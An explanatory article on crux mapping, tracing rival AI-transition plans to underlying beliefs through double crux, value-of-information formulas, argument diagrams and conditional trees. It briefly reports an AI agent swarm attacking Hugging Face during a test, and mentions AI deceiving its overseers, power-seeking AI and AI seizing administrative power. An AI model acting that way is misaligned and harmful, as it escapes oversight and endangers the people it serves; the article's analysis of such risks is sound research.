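# Crux mapping: tracing rival plans for the AI transition to the beliefs behind them

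## Rival plans and the attempt to trace them to a few beliefs

Crux mapping is a way to explain a disagreement by finding the few beliefs that, if they changed, would change what each side concludes, and setting aside the many other points on which the sides differ. In AI policy, people use it in particular on the question of what the world should do as AI approaches and passes human ability. Informed people recommend opposite answers to that question after reading much the same evidence.

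The debate in autumn 2026 is a clear example of rival plans. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, cited the attack when he called for a coordinated slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX backed him. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta answered that competition and liability already gave each company enough reason to be careful, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia saw no need for new regulation, according to TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears* (2026). David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, went further and asked for an immediate, indefinite, international moratorium in The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. The journalist Eoin Higgins argued in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026) that the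 attack showed much less than people claimed, and he attributed it to agents that OpenAI had not properly restricted. Ignorance does not explain this split well, since several of the people who disagree run the companies that build the systems.

### Four prescriptions

A transition plan is a published proposal for what governments, companies or researchers should do as AI approaches and passes human ability. Plans tend to mix this advice, or prescription, with claims about what is true. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are unusually open about this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call their title phrase a description of current AI, a prediction about its future and a prescription for how to treat it. Much of the published advice is close to one of four prescriptions.

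Under a global moratorium, states would agree to halt work toward superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly everything) in every country until development can continue without catastrophic risk. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would cap any training run at 10²⁴ floating-point operations. By 2025, about 30 models had already exceeded ten times that amount, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

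Strategic advantage is a plan in which the United States, alone or with allies, builds powerful and controllable AI first and uses its lead to keep others from obtaining dangerous systems. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for this plan in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, reasoning that powerful AI is near and the pressure to race is too strong to escape.

Cooperative development would let several developers continue under national and international rules, to keep careful developers ahead of careless ones. Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes a current version of this plan. TimesLIVE summarised its three steps as stronger testing and independent evaluation of advanced models, coordination among the leading companies, and international cooperation.

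The remaining plan is to treat AI as ordinary technology that societies absorb over decades, as they absorbed electricity, without drastic intervention. Its best-known advocates, Narayanan and Kapoor, want governments to invest in resilience (the capacity to limit harm when shocks come) and to reject nonproliferation (policies that restrict who can obtain powerful AI).

### Cruxes and crux maps

A crux is a belief that, if changed, would change a person's conclusion. Someone might support a moratorium because she thinks nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. If proof of a reliable method would lead her to support regulated development instead, her belief about control is a crux. If she would still want the moratorium because she fears what a handful of companies would do with an obedient superintelligence, that belief is not a crux, even if she often cites it.

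A crux map is any diagram, table or list that traces a disagreement to a small set of cruxes. A list of contested questions is not enough. The Indian Express, for example, listed several questions in the 2026 dispute: whether AI has become dangerous enough to justify slowing down, whether the laboratories' voluntary promises suffice, whether governments should impose restrictions, and whether an American slowdown is credible if China accepts no comparable limits. The third question is about what should be done, which is the disagreement a crux map has to explain. Each of the others would need a link from its answer to the advice that follows from it.

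Alignment and timelines come up repeatedly in these maps. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, and timelines are beliefs about when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Both appear in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay that Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with their opponents from the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and then advances rapidly. Three members of that team gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for "strong AGI", which the group defined as systems that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. Everyone in the group agreed that alignment is unsolved, but they disagreed about how much depends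 on solving it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other forms of control to provide much of the protection, while the *AI 2027* team expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

The most modest use of a crux map is to understand an opponent. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) examines the feud between researchers who work on present harms, such as biased software, and researchers who worry about AI that nobody can control. It traces much of the quarrel to one estimate, how likely uncontrollable AI is. That estimate affects disputes about money, urgency, regulation and good faith. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible may well suspect that people who talk about it have another motive. Knowing the estimate behind a policy makes the other side seem more sincere.

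Maps also help people choose what to research. Bristow and colleagues recommend that opponents run joint studies to find testable cruxes, and Narayanan and Kapoor want funders to pay for similar work. *Common Ground* set out to devise measurements that would distinguish its two futures before either arrives.

Crux mapping could give policymakers a list of things to watch. If the choice between resilience and nonproliferation depends on how hard AI is to control, a government can monitor that and prepare to change course. People in opposed camps have given reasons to doubt that this will work. Irving (2026), who puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, titled his piece *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*. Narayanan and Kapoor, who do not share that fear, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay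 that evidence is unlikely to resolve the deeper differences, which lie in worldview and habits of reasoning. A map could still show policymakers what the argument is about, but it is unlikely to end it.

### Where a difference in advice can come from

Two advisers can disagree because they differ in their beliefs about the world, their values, their attitude to risk, the options open to them or what they mean by their words. A calculation with invented numbers helps to distinguish these causes.

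Suppose that carrying on with AI development has a 10% chance of existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers), worth −100 on some scale, and a 90% chance of prosperity, worth +50. A moratorium is sure to bring a result worth +10. Carrying on then has an expected value of 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35, so an adviser who goes by expected value carries on. Her colleague can arrive at the opposite advice by several routes:

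- He believes the chance of catastrophe is 30%, which brings the figure for carrying on down to 5.
- He keeps her 10% but sets the catastrophe at −1,000, because he counts all the generations who would never live. The figure falls to −55.
- He accepts every one of her numbers and judges each option by its worst outcome.

He might also agree with her about everything else but advise differently because he thinks no government will grant a moratorium. Or they may mean different things by the word.

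Actual disputes contain all of these. Most maps are meant to find beliefs about the world, which include beliefs about what counts as evidence. *Why They Disagree* (2025) compares the investor Marc Andreessen with MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and finds that one root of their dispute is whether arguments for existential risk have testable content. More data about AI models would not obviously settle that question.

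Bristow and colleagues contrast two values: a broadly utilitarian concern for the greatest number of people, including future generations, and a concern for those who carry the heaviest burdens now. Narayanan and Kapoor add liberty, arguing that a state should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who accepts this principle may oppose licences for AI models at a level of risk where a utilitarian would demand them.

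Attitude to risk is harder to isolate. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) accepts a moderate existential risk and still opposes a pause. The post also relies on a belief, that a pause would probably scare off investors and bring on an AI winter, and on a value judgment, that never developing superintelligence would be worse than taking the risk, so it is unclear how much a taste for gambling explains. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to gamble on such terms. They say that nobody has a class of similar past events or a precise model from which to get a figure such as 10%, and they prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out wrong.

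An adviser's recommendations can change with the options available, even when their beliefs about AI do not. At the DealBook Summit in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. He gave a political reason, saying that he used to favour narrow technical rules but that the companies had blocked them for years, which left "a more blunt intervention". Max Hodak, a co-founder of Neuralink, also raised a political point in his reply, saying that enforcing a pause would take a surveillance state (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* comes from the opposite camp but makes a similarly structured argument that governments that fail to invest in resilience may be forced into extraordinary measures that cost more and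 work less well.

The plan someone recommends can also depend on who would carry it out. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, supports a coordinated slowdown but advises any single laboratory against stopping alone, because he thinks losing one company would slow progress by less than 10%. Scher and colleagues concede in the 2026 conference version of their treaty proposal that the political will for it does not yet exist. Judgements about feasibility are, strictly speaking, beliefs about the world, but a map that covers only alignment and timelines will miss them.

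Differences in wording can create a disagreement or hide one. Amodei has said that pacing does not mean stopping, while Nathan Lambert argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier that companies are supposed to pace. Two people could both support pacing and expect quite different things. Probability estimates can cause the same confusion. Huang's 0% chance of the end of the world was about the year 2030, while Irving's 50% was about smarter-than-human AI, so the two figures don't directly contradict each other.

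Temperament and an employer's interests may also matter indirectly, since they could explain how somebody came to hold a belief or value, or why somebody professes it in public.

### What a map must do to count as an explanation

A map can be tidy and explain nothing. To count as an explanation it must meet three conditions.

A crux map must cover the real differences. Bristow and colleagues object to two-camp maps because regulators, open-source developers, security professionals, libertarians and people outside the rich countries all have positions of their own, and many individuals combine views from both stereotypes. A map can also miss differences between countries. China called the American companies' proposal a "Cold War tactic", a phrase quoted in the heading of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, and cruxes drawn only from American chief executives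 won't explain that objection.

A belief is a crux only if changing it would change the prescription. In the invented calculation, the adviser who goes by expected value would switch to a moratorium once the chance of catastrophe passed about 27%, so that probability is a crux for her. Her colleague, who looks only at the worst outcome, would give the same advice at any probability above zero, so even a huge difference between their forecasts might explain nothing about his advice. Published plans seldom include enough information to run this check. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if strong AGI arrived and spread within a decade, their view of AI would have failed or stopped being useful. They also want policymakers to be ready to change course if AI's trajectory changes. To tell whether their forecast is a crux, a mapper would still have to ask them which course they would then recommend.

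Finally, the people on a map must recognise the reasons it attributes to them. *Common Ground* went through rewrites until each of its authors was satisfied that it represented their views, but most maps have one author describing many people. That author is at high risk of misdescribing them when the beliefs are fundamental. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor remark that mutually contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. An outsider may therefore say that someone's crux is a premise which that person has never thought of as open to question. People can be wrong about why they believe what they do, so their recognition does not prove a map right. But if both camps reject the reasons on the map, its author needs strong independent evidence that those reasons do explain their beliefs.

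## When a belief counts as a crux, and how to measure it

A double crux is a belief that two people disagree about and that is a crux for both of them. LessWrong's *Double Crux* gives the example of two people who disagree about whether a lake is safe to swim in. One thinks there are crocodiles in the lake, the other thinks there are none, and either would change their mind about swimming if they changed it about the crocodiles. They can check the lake for crocodiles instead of arguing about whether it is safe.

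The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught reasoning at workshops, built a conversation technique around this idea. Duncan Sabien, a CFAR instructor, described the technique in a 2016 essay and again in CFAR's handbook. His definition of a crux works well for all-or-nothing beliefs, as in the crocodile example, but less well for beliefs that come in degrees, as most beliefs about AI do.

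### The double crux procedure

Two people start with a disputed statement A, such as "middle school students should wear uniforms". They look for another disputed statement B such that the person who accepts A would reject A if B were false, and the person who rejects A would accept A if B were true. CFAR's example of B is that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. Ideally B is more concrete than A and easier to check. If it isn't, the pair can repeat the search with B as the starting statement.

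The essay lists four preconditions. Both people must be able to think that they might be the one who is wrong. They must assume good faith, and believe that a well-defined question has a true answer even if nobody can find it. They also need some curiosity about the truth, or at least about how the other person thinks. If only one of them knows the technique, that person has to supply most of this, and CFAR warns that an angry opponent may think a request for underlying reasons is a trap.

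The procedure then has five steps, shown here with an invented dispute about AI:

1. **Find a disagreement.** The two people may hold opposite beliefs, or the same belief with different confidence, such as 60% and 90%.
2. **Make it concrete.** They define their terms and pick a test case, preferably one about an action. "Should the world slow down AI?" might become "Should the United States and China halt training runs above a stated size for two years?"
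3. **Look for double cruxes.** Each person lists their own cruxes and compares lists, or they search together by saying what would make them stop believing something. A supporter of the halt might say that she would drop it if developers could reliably shut down their most capable models.
4. **Check the result from both sides.** Each imagines that the answer is known and notices any reluctance to change their mind. An opponent of the halt may first agree that failed shutdown tests would persuade him, then realise that he would still object because he expects governments to cheat.
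5. **Repeat.** In this case the pair would move on to cheating.

Sabien's handbook chapter *Double Crux* counts it as a success when two people accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about the original claim, A. For example, they might agree that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying, and should not if they don't.

Although A and B are equivalent for these two people, B can still explain A because it doesn't merely restate it. Researchers can test B by counting incidents of bullying, but they can't test in that way whether schools *should* do something. The shared if-then statement also contains a value judgement, that less bullying is worth the cost and nuisance of uniforms, so the technique works best between people who already want similar things.

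Assuming good faith also needs a better defence than the handbook provides. Sabien imagines a bag of marbles, 70% black and 30% white. Someone who always guesses black will be right 70% of the time, while someone who randomly guesses black 70% of the time and white 30% will be right only 58% of the time. He concludes that if most people are honest, it is best to start by treating everyone as honest. This argument treats all mistakes as equally bad, but a regulator who wrongly trusts one AI company might do more damage than one who wrongly suspects several.

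The handbook calls the technique preliminary and says it "has yet to receive formal study". Dan, a CFAR member who gave only his first name, listed six disputes in which he expected it to be especially useful. One is between two co-founders over whether to put most of their effort into their product, and another is between two housemates over whether to have music at a dinner party. In all six, the people will act on the answer, each is one of the other's best sources of information, and probably neither has a clear model of their own reasoning yet.

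People who propose rival AI plans fit that description poorly. Several have already explained their reasoning at great length, and much of what they need to know has to come from experiments. A reader of Sabien's chapter complained of a similar mismatch after trying the technique with several rationalists. He compared them to people who know no medicine and try to judge a surgeon's work by searching their own beliefs for a crux, when they could read a book on surgery.

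### Conclusions with no single hinge

People who disagree may not share a crux. *Contra double crux* (Lewis, 2017) argues that double cruxes are rare on topics where reasonable people differ, because most beliefs on these topics rest on the balance of many considerations. An atheist who decides that the argument from evil fails will often remain an atheist for other reasons.

A reply to *Death by a Single Cut* gives a simpler example. Someone has two reasons to believe that his friend Albert has converted to Christianity: Albert told him so, and a mutual friend, Beth, says Albert told her too. If he learned that he had only dreamt the conversation with Albert, he would be less sure, but Beth's word would still make the conversion likely. Neither piece of evidence is a crux. He could combine them into one reason, "they both told me", but any set of reasons can be combined this way, so we learn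 nothing from doing so about how the belief works.

CFAR's essay allows for people who have something like eight "co-cruxes", any five of which would be enough to support their conclusion, and advises them to say so and carry on. Someone who accepts all eight can lose any three and keep her conclusion, but losing any four would change her mind. So none of the eight is a crux by itself, but there are 70 possible sets of four. *A taxonomy of cruxes* calls such a set a conjunctive crux and describes these sets as common. The label is accurate, but a mapmaker who listed all 70 would not have traced the disagreement to a few beliefs.

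Lewis also points out that cruxes can be asymmetric. One person might want a moratorium only because nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, while her opponent might reject it only because he thinks enforcing it would take a surveillance state. Proof that alignment is easy would change her mind, but proof that it is hard wouldn't change his, so each has a crux but they have no double crux. A good map can still show both beliefs, as long as it doesn't present either one as enough to settle the whole dispute.

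Lewis recommends arguing as good philosophers do. Each person offers their strongest considerations, the two rank them by how much each might shift somebody's confidence, and they discuss them in that order until another topic looks more promising. He suspects that the benefits of double crux come from humility and good faith, so that people who meet its preconditions would do as well without it. That question remains open because the technique hasn't been formally studied, but his point about confidence stands. Two people can agree that a consideration counts against building AI and differ only on how strongly it counts. A map of their dispute needs numbers, because there is no statement that one would mark true and the other false.

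### The point at which a prescription changes

Policy advice makes the idea of changing one's mind easier to define, because an adviser has to choose between actions. Let *s* stand for a possible state of the world and *p(s)* for the probability that the adviser gives it. Let *u(a,s)* stand for how good the result would be if governments took action *a* in that state. An adviser who goes by expected value prescribes the action with the highest total of

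Σ p(s) · u(a,s), added up over all the states s.

Take two actions, two states and some invented scores:

| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | 0 |
| Pause | 80 | 40 |

An unnecessary pause costs 20 points and a necessary one saves 40. If *h* is the probability that alignment is hard, the expected scores are

Build now: 100 · (1 − h) + 0 · h = 100 − 100h

Pause: 80 · (1 − h) + 40 · h = 80 − 40h

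Building scores higher when 100 − 100h is greater than 80 − 40h, which happens when h is below 1/3. At h = 1/3, both actions score about 66.7. Different values would move the threshold.

A belief is a crux only if plausible changes would carry it across a threshold like this one. The size of a disagreement is a poor guide to whether that will happen:

| Probability that alignment is hard | Build now | Pause | Prescription |
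|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 78 | Build |
| 30% | 70 | 68 | Build |
| 36% | 64 | 65.6 | Pause |
| 95% | 5 | 42 | Pause |

The advisers at 36% and 95% give the same advice although their forecasts are 59 points apart, while those at 30% and 36% are only 6 points apart and give opposite advice. A mapmaker who looked for the widest gap in forecasts would therefore pick the wrong pair. The two advisers near the threshold may argue fiercely in public, but by their own estimates neither would lose much by giving way, since one thinks building is better by 2 points and the other prefers a pause by 1.6.

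The word "plausible" matters in the definition because CFAR's test is whether someone would change their mind if B turned out to be false, which amounts to moving a probability all the way to 0% or 100%. With the table above, certainty would settle the matter for everyone, so "Alignment is hard" is a double crux for any two advisers on opposite sides of 1/3, even if one gives it a 1% probability and the other 99%. CFAR's test correctly identifies what those two disagree about, but the evidence they are likely to see may not change either adviser's mind.

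A consistent forecaster's current probability equals the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Anyone who expects to be more worried next year should therefore be more worried now. This means a person with probability *p* can give at most a *p/t* chance of later reaching a higher probability *t*. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, applies this limit to people who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%. Such people cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever going above 1%.

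If the threshold is 1/3, someone who puts a belief at 0.1% can consistently give at most a 0.3% chance of ever reaching it, while someone at 25% can give up to 75%. Similarly, an adviser at 95% can give at most a 7.5% chance of ever coming down to 1/3. People far from a threshold can therefore look stubborn when they say they are unlikely to reach it, even though consistency requires them to say so.

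### Value of information

Rosenberg and colleagues, who work with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked AI sceptics and people concerned about AI to find questions whose answers, mostly due by 2030, would change their forecasts of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. They ranked the questions using two measures.

A question's value of information is how far learning its answer is expected to move one person's forecast. The measure accounts for how likely each answer is, so an event that would terrify someone but that she considers almost impossible scores low. Rosenberg and colleagues call such an event a "red flag" instead of a crux.

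They use a logarithmic scale, because they think a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Write U for the catastrophe and C for a "yes" to the candidate question. Their published figures fit this formula:

VOI = H(U) − [P(C) · H(U given C) + P(not C) · H(U given not C)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a probability *p* it is −p · log₁₀ p − (1 − p) · log₁₀ (1 − p), which is zero when the person is certain and highest at 50%. The value of information is how much uncertainty she expects the answer to remove. Learning whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all of it, so the maximum value of information is H(U).

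In one of the report's examples, a forecaster gives a 25% chance of catastrophe. She sees a 20% chance that the answer to some question will be yes, and in that case her forecast would fall to 6.2%. The other three numbers determine her forecast after a no:

(0.25 − 0.20 × 0.062) / 0.80 = 0.297, or 29.7%.

- Her entropy now is 0.2442.
- It would be 0.1009 after a yes and 0.2642 after a no.
- The weighted average is 0.20 × 0.1009 + 0.80 × 0.2642 = 0.2315.
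- The value of information is 0.2442 − 0.2315 = 0.0127, about 5.2% of the maximum.

Rosenberg and colleagues equate the example with 5.29%, and rounding in the inputs can account for the difference. Her forecast would drop by 18.8 points one time in five and rise by 4.7 points the rest of the time, moving about 7.5 points on average. A "no" would leave her slightly less certain, since 29.7% is closer to 50% than her original forecast.

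Percentages of the maximum are hard to compare between people. In the report's matching example, a sceptic's forecast starts at 1% and goes to 3.37% after a yes or 0.41% after a no, again with a 20% chance of yes. His forecast would move by less than one point on average, but the formula gives about 9% of his maximum because he started with so little uncertainty.

A policymaker also can't tell from a high score whether the event in the question would be good or bad. Suppose a forecaster would be more worried if the United States passed strict AI regulations by 2030. She may think the rules would reduce the risk, but that Congress would pass them only after something alarming had happened. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most of their participants reasoned this way, treating each event as a sign of what else was going on.

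### Value of discrimination

A question can matter a great deal to two people even if answering it would not bring them closer. The value of discrimination is how much learning the answer is expected to narrow the gap between their forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues call a question convergent if this value is positive and divergent if it is negative, meaning the answer is expected to widen the gap.

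They again use a logarithmic scale, and measure the gap by how much Alice would gain in log score by adopting Bob's forecast if Bob is right, and how much Bob would gain by adopting hers if she is. (A log score rewards forecasters according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened.) If Alice's forecast is *a* and Bob's is *b*, those two expected gains add up to

D(a,b) = (a − b) · [log(a / (1 − a)) − log(b / (1 − b))]

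and the value of discrimination is the gap now minus the average gap afterwards:

VOD = D now − [w · D after yes + (1 − w) · D after no]

where *w* is the probability of a yes. Alice and Bob may disagree about that as well, so anyone who uses the formula needs a rule for choosing or combining their two probabilities.

In the report's example, Alice puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030. Without such growth, Alice would say about 0.1% and Bob about 0.7%. They disagree mainly about how likely the growth is, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%. With natural logarithms, D is 1.63 now, and would be zero if the growth happened and about 0.012 if it didn't. Learning whether it happened would therefore remove more than 99% of the gap, whichever of their probabilities we use for *w*. Rosenberg and colleagues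 give 99.3%.

Alice and Bob, who are invented, have an almost perfect double crux. The report suggests that people who disagree strongly will seldom find one question that resolves so much of their disagreement. One of the best questions its real participants found would be expected to narrow a 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 points.

Two of those participants, under the aliases Vincent and Stella, show how a question can be divergent. Both belonged to the concerned group, and the question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Vincent saw such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and would go to 60% if it happened and 13.9% if it didn't. Stella saw it as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, partly because the question excluded production by AI outside human control. She would go to 1% if it happened and 19.8% if it didn't.

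Their answers imply current forecasts of about 30% and 10%. That 20-point gap would shrink to 6 points without the growth and widen to 59 with it. The average gap after they learn whether the growth happened is about 25 points using Vincent's 35% chance of growth, and about 34 using Stella's 52%. Growth matters to both of them, but they do not share the if-then statements that a double crux requires.

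### Why a forecast can move while the prescription stays put

Neither formula contains an action or a payoff, so a question can score well on both and have no effect on anyone's advice. Suppose the forecaster at 25% had been estimating the chance that alignment is hard, and used the table of scores above. She would recommend building, by 75 to 70. She would still recommend it if the answer to her question were yes (93.8 to 77.5) or no (70.3 to 68.1). The answer could move her estimate by almost 19 points without changing her advice, so she would have no reason to wait for it.

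Compare a second, invented question, also with a 20% chance of yes, that would take her to 45% after a yes and 20% after a no:

| | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast after yes / no | 6.2% / 29.7% | 45% / 20% |
| Share of uncertainty removed | 5.2% | 4.3% |
| Prescription after yes / no | Build / build | Pause / build |
| Expected gain from learning the answer first | 0 | 1.4 points |

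If the answer to the second question is yes, she would choose a pause, which scores 62 points against 55 for the alternative. If she waits for the answer, her expected score is 0.20 × 62 + 0.80 × 80 = 76.4, compared with 75 if she decides now. A funder who ranked research projects by value of information would fund the first question, even though only the second could improve her decision.

The logarithmic scale adds to the problem by giving extra weight to changes among very small probabilities. In the table, every percentage point shifts the balance between building and pausing by 0.6 points, so a rise from 15% to 18% moves an adviser 30 times as far toward changing her prescription as a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%. The scale is reasonable for studying how people revise their forecasts, but it is a poor choice for predicting when they will change their advice.

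Thresholds can also be much lower than 1/3. One sceptic in the study wrote that "there should be no difference in the policy response" to a 1% chance and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die. His threshold is evidently below 1%, so settling which of those figures is right would not change the policy he wants.

At the end of the study, the median forecast for an existential catastrophe was 0.12% in one group and 20% in the other. If everyone in both groups restricted AI only above a risk of 1/3, neither median forecaster would restrict it. At a threshold of 5%, only the second would, and at 0.1%, both would. We can't tell from the forecasts alone which threshold anyone uses.

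Adding an option can also turn a belief into a crux. If the table includes regulated development, with a score of 92 if alignment is easy and 25 if it is hard, building is best when the probability that alignment is hard is below about 24%, regulated development is best between 24% and 44%, and a pause is best above that. The forecaster at 25% switches to regulated development, which beats building by a quarter of a point. The answer to the first question, which had no bearing on her advice before, is now worth waiting for, because a yes would take her back to building and a no would keep her with regulated development.

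## Maps drawn from arguments, probability trees and transcripts

Somebody has to choose the questions before anyone can calculate how far an answer would move a forecast. Mapmakers have found questions in published arguments, expert interviews and podcast transcripts, so their maps can include opponents who have never met and might refuse to. But the mapmaker has to decide what counts as a separate belief and which beliefs depend on which, and another mapmaker could decide differently.

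### Argument diagrams

*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) contains a diagram of the hypotheses that divide alignment researchers. Some boxes contain hypotheses, written as questions, and others contain problems, scenarios or approaches to research. An arrow means one box is evidence for another or bears on it more loosely. Some arrows are labelled "Yes", "No" or "Defer", with a line of reasoning alongside.

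One important question is whether the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, here a system that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant mental tasks) will act like a single agent pursuing goals. A researcher who answers yes has more reason to want something close to a proof of alignment and to fear a failure that nobody notices in time, since such a system might deceive its overseers. A researcher who expects a collection of specialised AI services can put more trust in trial and error. Those who think the idea of an agent is still too vague for anyone to answer the question can choose "Defer".

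Readers can give these answers without accepting these conclusions. Cottier and Shah warn them not to follow an arrow blindly, because they may disagree with the reasoning beside it. The diagram therefore shows where a crux might be, but not whose crux it is, because that depends on how much weight each person gives each arrow, which the diagram doesn't record.

Looking back, Cottier and Shah say they gave an idea a box on their map if it was closely connected to AI systems working against humans and somebody had explained it well enough for them to find it plausible. They left out premises that seemed uncontroversial among AI safety researchers, such as the claim that a system can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal. An outsider might reject those premises, and would then find no box for their main objection.

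A reader pointed out that the diagram's hypotheses are all technical. They leave out, for example, deliberate misuse of AI and whether AI researchers will be careful without outside pressure. These omissions make sense for the diagram's purpose, since its prescriptions are mostly kinds of research. The diagram could help explain why one person works on mathematical foundations and another on current machine learning, but not why one of them wants a moratorium.

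Another reader asked why an arrow ran from agent-like AI to a scenario in which AI outcompetes humans economically. The reply, written some months after the diagram, gave a likely reason, without certainty that it was the original one. According to the same reply, a different arrow was missing because the connection was too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget". A missing arrow might therefore mean that two beliefs are unrelated, or that their connection was left out to limit clutter.

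### Adding probabilities

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a larger model developed from this diagram, a literature review and conversations with experts. The model starts with analogies and general beliefs about AI, then covers the possible routes to high-level machine intelligence and how quickly abilities might grow. It also covers whether trained systems will develop goals of their own, what safety research could change, and how people might lose control of AI. The project implemented the model in software that can calculate the likelihood of various failures from the probabilities assigned to each hypothesis.

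Getting those probabilities from experts is harder than building the software. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, a post by the project team, separates two kinds of disagreement. If one person gives a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2030 and another is 90% confident that it will not arrive before 2050, they can enter their numbers in the same model. But if one thinks that AI will be aligned by default and the other thinks that almost no possible AI would be, they may need models with different structures. They may also mean different things by "high-level machine intelligence", in which case their forecasts are about different events.

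The team therefore wanted to begin with words instead of numbers. In a "pile sort", an expert sorts cards bearing AI terms into groups and explains the choices, adding or duplicating cards as needed. When the team described the exercise, they had tried it only among themselves, and long discussion was the only way they had found to summarise the results.

Experts also have hardly any empirical evidence about AI catastrophes, and the numbers they give are often best guesses, as Lohn (2026) notes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. He recommends ways of expressing uncertainty that do not require a probability. Guesses can still be useful on a crux map, which only has to show what people believe, but a result calculated from them can look better founded than the guesses themselves.

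A model with numbers can also go wrong because of an arrow that isn't there. Suppose two boxes, "powerful AI arrives suddenly" and "alignment methods fail", each have a 30% probability, and a catastrophe happens only if both are true. With no arrow between them, the model would multiply the two and put the catastrophe at 9%. But perhaps both depend on something the mapmaker left out, such as whether a single insight could make AI far more capable. Say there is a 20% chance that it could. If so, each event independently has a 90% chance, and if not, each has a 15% chance. The probability of each event is still 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 30%, but the probability of both is

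0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.15² = 18%.

Two people could assign the same probability to each of the two boxes, and one could still think the catastrophe twice as likely as the other does. If both would support a moratorium at any risk above 10%, and only one of their estimates is above that, they would give opposite advice, but a mapmaker who compared their answers box by box would find no crux.

### Conditional trees

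In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to propose the boxes rather than choosing them on their own. Their team at the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (generalists with outstanding forecasting records). Each interview began with the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The team defined such an extinction as a fall in the world population to below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause.

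The interviewee then named events that would significantly change that probability. Each event becomes a fork in a tree, with one branch for yes, one for no, and a new probability of extinction at the end of each. Either branch can fork again. An event qualified only if the interviewee thought it at least 10% likely, but that could mean 10% likely if an earlier event had happened, so an event at the second fork might have only a 1% chance overall.

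The team turned the proposals into 75 questions with exact conditions. One question asked about AI taking administrative power away from people. The answer would be yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country kept at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Several other conditions would also be enough, such as an asset freeze that affected at least 1% of the population for over a year. Exact conditions let everyone agree later on what happened, but they also replace the expert's original worry with the team's version, which would not count a freeze that lasted eleven months.

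Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their forecast of extinction after a yes or a no. The team used these answers to rank the questions by value of information. It compared 13 of them with the ten most popular AI questions on two public forecasting platforms, by the share of a forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would be expected to remove:

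| Question | Average share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI takes administrative power away from people | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% |
| Developers have to try to disable a power-seeking AI | 1.59% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible | 1.37% |
| Best question from the platforms, on the success of "superalignment" | 0.28% |

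Nine of the 13 scored higher than every platform question. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. The platform questions are a fairly weak comparison, because people on forecasting platforms tend to choose questions that interest them, whether or not the answers are relevant to extinction. Even the best question would remove only about 6% of the average forecaster's uncertainty. We also can't add the scores together, because two alarming events might give a forecaster much the same information.

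The ranking also depends on who does the rating. Superforecasters found questions about concrete harm more useful than experts did, while experts put more weight on whether anyone had succeeded in aligning AI. McCaslin and colleagues call the evidence for this difference weak, and they can't say what caused it. All the experts were highly concerned about AI and all the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so the two groups differed in outlook as well as training.

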